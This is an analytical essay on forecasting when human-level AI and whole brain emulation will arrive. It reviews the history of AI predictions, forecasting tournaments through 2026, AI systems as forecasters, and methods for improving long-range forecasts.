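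Metaculus users give a 1% chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. That figure leaves out the futures most favourable to emulation, because Metaculus will void the question if neither emulation nor human-level AI arrives before 2060. A long and effective ban on advanced AI that left neuroscience alone would raise the chance, but it would also remove the AI tools that are making connectomes cheaper.

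### An early hump in the distribution

If AI probably comes first and might then speed up neuroscience, the probability distribution for when whole brain emulation arrives should have two peaks, one in the years after capable AI arrives and another much later, when human researchers would achieve emulation without AI's help.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI that can do the neuroscience a 50% chance of arriving by about 2035, and thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody would then fund and finish an emulation within about a decade. The fast route gets 0.5 × 30%, or 15%. If *w* is this weight, the overall curve is

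*F(t) = w × F_fast(t) + (1 − w) × F_slow(t)*.

For simplicity, we spread the fast route's arrival dates evenly from 2030 to 2045. For the slow route, we use the neuroscientists' dates, starting in 2045 and joined by straight lines. With *w* at 15%, WBE has a 1% chance of arriving in each year from 2030 to 2045. The chance drops to about 0.3% a year until 2075, then rises to about 0.7% a year until 2125.

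| Weight on the fast route | Chance by 2045 | Chance by 2075 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 2125 |
| 15% | 15% | 24% | 2114 |
| 40% | 40% | 46% | 2083 |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 2042 |

The median is a poor summary of such a curve. Raising the weight from 0% to 15% shifts the median by only 11 years, although the chance of WBE by 2045 rises from zero to about one in seven. Raising the weight from 40% to 60% shifts the median by 41 years, so two people with medians of 2042 and 2083 may agree on all the neuroscience and disagree only about whether anyone will use AI to build an emulation.

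The weight depends on judgements about how capable AI will be in the 2030s and whether anyone who has that AI will spend billions of dollars on emulation. There is very little evidence about either. Metaculus's 1% would make the hump almost invisible. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030, and thinks people will badly want to preserve particular minds, could defend a weight of 40%.

Early AI could also make WBE less likely in the long run, by doing the work that people wanted emulations for. In the example with a 15% weight, there is another 35% chance that capable AI arrives early and nobody builds an emulation quickly. If nobody ever builds one in half of those cases, the median date for WBE moves back to about 2128, slightly later than the neuroscientists' median. The chance of WBE by 2045 is still 15%.

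## How accurate have forecasts of AI turned out to be?

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which is close to today's definition of HLMI. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he said the magazine had misquoted him.

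People remember these predictions partly because they failed, so judging AI forecasting by them makes it look worse than it was. A fairer test has to include forgotten predictions too. The median answer in Michie's 1972 survey was about 50 years, which suggests that most computer scientists were much more cautious than Simon and Minsky.

### Sixty years of published predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions that two researchers had found by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI.

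Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year. If the prediction was a range, he used the midpoint, and if it gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a survey, he used the median expert's answer. If someone predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. Armstrong says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he made judgement calls on phrases like "within thirty years", which could mean 30 years away or a range with its midpoint 15 years away. The data included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer believed.

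The predictions disagreed widely, often by 50 years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which was the range given by 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). One possible explanation is that predicting AI in about 20 years makes a researcher's work seem important, but the date is too distant to embarrass them during their career. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 clustered in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI.

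They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the same data, gives further evidence against the theory. If it were true, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was only −0.017.

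### The mistake about experts

The finding about experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction. In that column, "expert authority" covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Moravec and Kurzweil appeared in both groups, and the "experts" included Brad Darrach, the journalist whose *Life* article quoted Minsky. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

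Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters. The table combines his results with the median dates that AI Impacts calculated for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

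The groups now look quite different, but they are small. The median for AGI researchers comes from 13 predictions, and the median for "everyone else" comes from six. AGI researchers may know more about the subject, or they may have chosen it because they already expected AGI soon.

AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey summaries and statements that were not about general AI, then added a few new predictions, bringing the total to 65. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, which was the median for the whole set. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time, so the earliest forecasters were probably unusually optimistic. People who made public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, probably because those with exciting views are more likely to publicise them.

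Even in the new analysis, 36% of predictions were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead. This is weak evidence that people choose dates out of habit, but it does not show that the dates are wrong. Someone who always says "20 years" will be wrong for decades before being right once. That answer was badly wrong in 1965, but someone who gave it in 2010 now looks reasonable. The median date in the original data was 2030, so at least half of the predictions have not yet come due.

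### Test scores before and after ChatGPT

Since about 2019, forecasters have answered many more questions that resolve within a few years. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus that year, with cash prizes for accuracy, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined where each answer fell within the distribution Metaculus had forecast. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about a tenth of the answers should fall in each tenth of the distribution.

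Overall, the answers fitted this pattern, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Metaculus users underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the computing questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so they had little to do with AI.

The forecasts were also not very accurate. Metaculus used a log score, where higher is better and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores 0. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for questions of the same type across the whole site. When users overestimated progress, they usually did so by a lot, with the answer falling below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th.

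*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a forecasting experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated how well AI systems would score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. By the second year the AI experts had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

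The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a similar result on a larger scale. It had 169 participants in 2022, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. These are the probabilities that participants had given to four results AI went on to achieve, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament:

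| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters clearly underestimated AI progress, but by much less than multiplying their four probabilities suggests. Multiplying gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but this assumes the results were independent, and all of them depended on how fast AI was improving in general. The chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The real figure must be somewhere between the two.

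The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, which may be because they understood it better, or only because experts are more hopeful about the technologies they study. Such optimism could also explain why they did worse on the climate questions. Superforecasters expected devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups were also too optimistic about the price of clean hydrogen, and the experts were again further off.

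Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did better than the individual forecasters. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical person's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. These results give some support to forecasting AI from trends, at least over two or three years. However, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

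### Forecasts for 2025

One group did predict AI test scores well. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports the answers of 421 people to a survey that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
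| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

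Most of these forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so it is not surprising that they expected fast progress. Some also answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to 71.7%.

Even this optimistic group expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. The survey had given respondents an outdated figure for OpenAI, and the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, when it actually grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the true starting point would have given only $19.2 billion.

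The same people also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for those three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

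### What the experts' panel missed

The LEAP panel, which began six months later, was less accurate about test scores. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panellists expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, but AI scored 53% a year before then.

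Todd attributes his errors partly to misunderstanding how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, since both roughly double the odds of solving a problem. A forecaster who expects scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each year will predict much too little progress once they start to climb. Todd was also unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends.

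More recent forecasts were also too low. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long AI's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April, around when the panellists answered. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

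### Forecasts of progress in mathematics

The largest misses were in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. This is a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the Millennium Prize problems. Several groups had forecast when AI would solve such a problem:

| Forecasters | When they answered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 |
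| 17 Metaculus users | from October 2024 | 50% by December 2035 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | 60% by 2040 |
| Leading human and AI forecasters | summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 |

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, which can take years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* used an easier milestone, which AI could also meet by giving mathematicians substantial help. Even so, the experts gave a 40% chance that AI would not meet it by 2040.

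The forecast from summer 2026, in Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), is the hardest to excuse because the forecasters made it only months before the result. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) notes that by July AI had made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own. An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so this forecast alone proves little, but it missed in the same direction as nearly all the others.

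A few people expected the breakthrough. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make this kind of progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. He had assumed that producing new ideas would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

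### Forecasts that were too fast

The leaders of AI companies have mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd finds that events they predicted for the next six months usually took between six and 18 months. If they are wrong by the same proportion over longer periods, something they expect in three years could take up to nine.

Progress has also been slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated the pace of progress on each measurable quantity as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they estimated an overall pace of about 65%, and by July newer data had raised this to about 75%. Todd reports that the estimate was 70–90% by August.

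The scenario overestimated progress on SWE-Bench, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025, while the best system reached 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion four months earlier than it was. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas the real leader, Anthropic, was earning about $65 billion.

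The estimate of the overall pace depends on how the graders average the results. In February, they got 58–66% of the predicted pace by weighting each category of prediction equally, and 75% by averaging all the individual predictions. The result also depends on which version of a prediction they use. METR's time horizon had grown at 104% of the pace predicted by the forecasters' original model, but at only 66% of the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, though they published the full list of predictions and results so that others could check it.

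In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. If events since April 2025 continued at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, AI would take over coding between March and October 2027 and become superintelligent between spring 2028 and spring 2029. This assumes a constant pace, which is doubtful because progress in the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development.

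AI's effects on the wider economy have been smaller than its test scores might suggest. Todd finds no large effect so far on economic output or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters expected. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI is becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it later. The 2025 survey results mostly fit this view, except that revenue grew faster than either group expected. Fast revenue growth is compatible with a small effect on the economy, since revenue of $100 billion is still only about 0.1% of world output.

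### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now make forecasts itself. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, July 2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models had better Brier scores than the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

In early 2026, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity, meaning that its scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of skilled humans. By November, Alexander had written that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

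Some people have objected to the comparison. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, notes that the human scores came from a single round of forecasting in 2024. The AI systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or share prices, where quick access to data helps a lot. The institute also tests many AI systems, so one may get a high score by luck. *The Copier Line* reports that Good Judgment repeated its complaint about the old human scores after the July announcement.

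Competitions where people and AI systems forecast the same events at the same time avoid most of these problems. On 20 August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, still compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, but the results make it hard to argue that AI's success comes only from ForecastBench's design.

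AI forecasting systems have so far been much less useful for predicting AI itself. Like the best human forecasters, they underestimated its progress, and both groups gave a 5% chance of a Millennium Prize solution. De Neufville explains that AI forecasters base almost every step on historical rates and detailed analysis. That works well for elections and prices, but it may make them slow to expect something that has never happened. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions. This is a serious weakness for predicting AGI, because most forecasts of its arrival are conditional.

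### Do good short-range forecasters have better long-range dates?

So far, accuracy on short-range questions has been little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and the probabilities they gave for disasters this century. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on AI systems' test scores next year and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if one of them thinks the tests have little to do with real work.

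Judging by the tournament's own figures, a good short-range score can change a long-range forecast only a little. The experts gave a 45.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 20.5%. Trusting the two groups equally gives a forecast of 33%. The experts' average probability for the four AI results was about 2.5 times as high as the superforecasters'. If we count the four results as a single surprise, because they were so closely related, the experts should now get about 72% of the weight, which raises the combined forecast to only 38%. Trusting the experts completely would raise it to 45.5%.

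More importantly, both groups expected slower progress than occurred, which this calculation leaves out. Their dates for AGI should probably move earlier too, but it is hard to say by how much. In August 2025, Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in about five years, but they reached 94% in 13 months, roughly five times as fast. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts expected AGI in 24 years. If it also came five times as fast, it would arrive in about 2031. But forecasters were roughly right about employment and economic output, and if those are the better guide, the experts' date of 2050 needs no correction. The size of the correction depends on whether AGI will arrive when AI masters hard tests or when it can do most people's jobs.

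The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* sets out a plan to compare the same participants' accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. One of the 2030 questions is whether Bostrom will have said that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he hasn't, which would be almost no evidence about which group better predicts when AGI will arrive.

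## Why is it hard to forecast decades ahead, and what can be done about it?

Among experienced professionals, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts tend to judge well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts tend to judge badly. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) attributes the difference to the tasks rather than the people. Experts do well when similar problems recur, when they soon find out whether they were right, and when what they are judging stays much the same. They also judge physical things, such as soil or grain, better than human behaviour.

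Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how experts go wrong, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they similarly concluded that skilled judgement needs reliable clues and enough practice to learn them. A nurse who has cared for many sick infants, for example, can notice an infection before blood tests detect it.

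Forecasting an arrival date meets almost none of these conditions:

| Condition | AI test scores a year ahead | Arrival of human-level AI | Arrival of human WBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | many tests, with new systems every few months | happens once | happens once |
| Quick feedback | within a year | after years or decades | probably after decades |
| Stable subject | partly | no, since methods, spending and policy all change | no, since AI may take over the research |

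Practice at the tasks in the first column may not help much with those in the others. Kahneman and Klein note that auditors who are good at checking accounts can be poor at spotting fraud, and that weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Similarly, a researcher may be good at guessing which experiment will work next month but have no special skill at predicting when AGI will arrive.

Kahneman and Klein called the long-term forecasting of political events "simply impossible". They relied on an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts did no better than newspaper readers. But hardly any of the forecasts in that study looked more than five years ahead, so it could not show how well experts forecast over decades. Their article is also about intuition. Extending a measured trend is a different method, although forecasters often use intuition to choose the level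 the trend has to reach.

### The evidence on long-range forecasts

We have little evidence about how accurate forecasts are over ten years or more. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for some on behalf of Open Philanthropy and found that most old forecasts could not be scored. Some were too vague. In 1964, forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without explaining whether a machine that could only play chess would count. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources gave different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

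Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether being right half the time was good or bad. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple trend or with the guesses of ordinary educated people, which would have shown how hard the questions were. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises later checked how the forecasts turned out.

Today's AI forecasters are mostly better at defining their terms and giving probabilities, but they still have to wait to learn whether their forecasts were right. A commenter in the online discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting* objected that the question was too general, because some things are obviously easier to predict than others.

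The best evidence so far supports that objection. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent only about a minute on each country.

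These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Subject | Years ahead | Giving every case the true average rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

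The comparison in the third column is demanding because it uses the true rates, which nobody could have known in advance. Even so, the nuclear experts' error at 25 years was half as large. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to the rest. But experts on borders did no better than anyone else, and errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

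Tetlock and colleagues warn against sweeping conclusions. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of being right, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The forecasters could also see which countries had weapons programmes and how earlier programmes had turned out. AI forecasters have no earlier case of human-level AI to learn from, so these results are closer to a best case for AI forecasts than a typical one.

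The study's questions about nuclear war are a closer match, because they too concern a single event. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average 11% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the experts scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same chance for 50 years (29% and 30%) and for 100 years (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had scored better didn't help with the longer forecasts. If a nuclear war had begun before 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the others, at 0.85 against 0.73.

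### When forecasts agree

Forecasters get so little feedback that they look to one another. Mowshowitz describes many people rethinking their dates after METR's report on Anthropic. He covers forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, among others. Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts do not confirm one another to the extent that they relied on the same investigation of one company.

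Some forecasters also borrow numbers directly. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo set his doubling time for coding uplift partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. That may well have improved his forecast, but it made the agreement between his forecast and Lifland's less informative. Cotra's and Davidson's models also shared an input, the low estimate of algorithmic progress that Astral Codex Ten criticized.

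Forecasters who never read each other's work may still agree because of who enters the field. Suppose informed people are evenly split between expecting AI early and expecting it late, and the first group is four times as likely to take up AI forecasting. Then 80% of forecasters will give early dates, although the evidence favours neither side.

Statisticians can calculate how much shared error matters. If *n* forecasts each have a typical error of *σ*, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, the variance of the error in their average is

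*σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)*.

With a typical error of ten years for each forecast, the error in the average is:

| Number of forecasts | No correlation | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 4.5 years | 6.6 years | 8.2 years |
| 20 | 2.2 years | 5.8 years | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3 years | 5.5 years | 7.7 years |

If the correlation between forecasts is 0.6, a thousand of them are worth less than two independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of AI dates, but it is surely well above zero. Kahneman and Klein add that people's confidence depends more on how well the evidence fits together than on how good it is. Several weak forecasts that share a source will fit together very well, so they can make people overconfident.

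### What a change of forecast proves

A consistent forecaster cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower a probability on average. Suppose someone gives arrival by 2035 a 40% chance and is waiting for a new study. There is a 25% chance that the study will raise the figure to 70%. If it doesn't, the figure has to fall to 30%, because 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. Anyone who expects their estimate to average 50% after reading the study should say 50% now.

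This rule is about averages, so it allows long runs in one direction. For example, suppose a forecaster always gives a 10% chance of arrival in the coming year. With 14 years left before some deadline, the chance of arrival in time is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or 77%. If nothing arrives, that chance falls to 65% with ten years left and 41% with five. Each year, a 90% chance of a fall is balanced by a 10% chance of a jump to 100%. The forecaster therefore has a 23% chance of revising downwards 14 times in a row. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the chance would be 1 in 16,384.

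The same forecaster's median date is always about 6.6 years away, since 0.9 raised to the power 6.6 is one half. The date keeps receding even though the forecaster has made no error, which critics often take a receding date to prove. There is a 35% chance that ten years will pass without an arrival, and a 4% chance that thirty will. Even someone who had given a median of 20 years every year since 1965 would have been assuming a 3.4% chance each year. That leaves a 12% chance of no arrival by 2026, so the forecaster's record would be poor but not bad enough to refute them.

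Postponing the predicted date of AGI is more suspicious when the forecaster had also predicted a particular path to it. If someone expects AGI once systems pass certain tests, and postpones the date even though systems passed those tests on time, they were probably wrong about what the tests meant.

Large swings back and forth can also be a warning sign. If a consistent forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squares of all the changes, including the last move to 0% or 100%, should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for a start at 40%. A forecaster who goes from 40% to 20%, then to 60% and back to 40%, has already reached 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.24 with the question still unresolved. One such case proves little, but the same pattern across many questions would show that the forecaster overreacts to news.

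Opinion about AI may have moved too much in this way. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the mood reversed just as he finished explaining why experts' dates were getting later. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at roughly the same fast rate since September 2024. The swing still partly reflected a real change, because steady improvement had finally made it quicker to delegate many coding tasks to an AI than to do them oneself.

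Repeated errors in one direction are better evidence of bias. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, but Alexander reports that some experts don't think this shows a problem. They have a point, because the errors are not independent: a single mistake about how quickly AI improves could cause all of them. But forecasters who have seen the pattern should correct for it, so if next year's forecasts are too low by a similar amount, it will be much harder to attribute that to bad luck.

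### Forecasts that change the outcome

Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and his predictions came true.

Forecasts of when AI will arrive can make it arrive earlier or later. Companies are investing perhaps $600 billion in AI this year, including data centres, according to Wiblin. They expect AI to become valuable enough to pay for this, and their spending makes early arrival more likely. But a forecast of early arrival can also lead people to try to prevent it. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and in the same post called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano has also called for a pause. More than 1,350 employees of leading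 AI companies have signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement calling for an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of AI development.

An invented example shows why this makes it hard to publish an accurate number. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows it down and a 20% chance if somebody does. Suppose also that the chance of a slowdown is half of whatever probability the forecaster publishes. Publishing *x* then makes the true probability

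*0.8 − 0.3x*.

If the forecaster publishes 80%, the true figure drops to 56%. Only a forecast of about 62% remains correct after people react to it. In practice, nobody knows how strongly governments and companies would react, which is a good reason to publish two separate numbers, the forecast assuming no slowdown and the chance of a slowdown.

Readers may also suspect that people who want a slowdown choose alarming dates, or that companies that need investors choose exciting ones. The AI Futures Project's record is evidence against the first suspicion in its own case, because the model it published in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gave later dates than its previous model.

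### What helps

Using several methods reduces the errors they do not share. In Tetlock's data, averaging the forecasters helped most at 25 years, probably because much of their disagreement at that distance was random. Writing a model down can help even if it contains only one person's opinions. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which a researcher built a formula for each of 29 clinicians from their past diagnoses. On new patients, the formulas almost always did better than the clinicians they were based on, because the formulas were consistent. This modestly supports simulations like Sandberg's, although the clinicians had skill for the formulas to capture, and nobody has yet shown skill at predicting when brain emulation will arrive.

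Forecasters should also allow for the chance that their model is wrong. In August, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He would get the same result by giving his model 80% of the weight and giving the other 20% to a view in which the chances are 20% and 40%. For 2030, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, and the 2035 figure follows in the same way.

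Forecasters need to allow for surprises in both directions. Halstead reasoned that unknown problems should mostly cause delay, which is true of many projects, but three months later METR's report on Anthropic surprised the group in the other direction. The choice of scoring rule can encourage forecasters to allow for such surprises. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and one who gave it 10% gets 0.81, a fairly small difference. With a logarithmic score, the first forecaster's penalty is twice the second's (4.6 compared with 2.3), which is why Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for rare catastrophes.

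Dated predictions of intermediate steps supply some of the feedback that long-range forecasts lack, and can show which part of a forecast is failing. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of *AI 2027*'s qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace. By August 2026, however, the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario had predicted, so its predictions about technology were holding up better than those about politics.

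The most useful steps are those whose likelihood is disputed between people who expect different arrival dates. If someone who expects AGI by 2030 gives a step an 80% chance and a sceptic gives it 20%, its success multiplies the odds of the first view by four. If both give it 90%, its success leaves the odds unchanged. Another mathematics result would probably change few minds now. Wiblin considers the gap between tidy tasks and messy real work one of the main unsettled questions, and describes trials in which AI systems manage a real café and a shop. For brain emulation, a worm model that learns as the living worm does would be a better test than another wiring map.

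Forecasters can make their mistakes easier to find by publishing the reasons for each revision as well as the new date, so that readers can see which assumption failed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explained that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps reaching eight-hour time horizons by August, but that this had not happened. In 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he revised his forecast towards faster progress. He had expected time horizons on programming tasks that are easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long.

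None of this will produce a precise date, so people also need plans that work for a range of dates. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027. A funder who spends everything by 2028 has nothing left if AGI comes in 2045, and one who only trains students for the 2040s will be too late if it comes in 2028. Dividing the money between early and late dates means doing less in either case, but it avoids complete failure.

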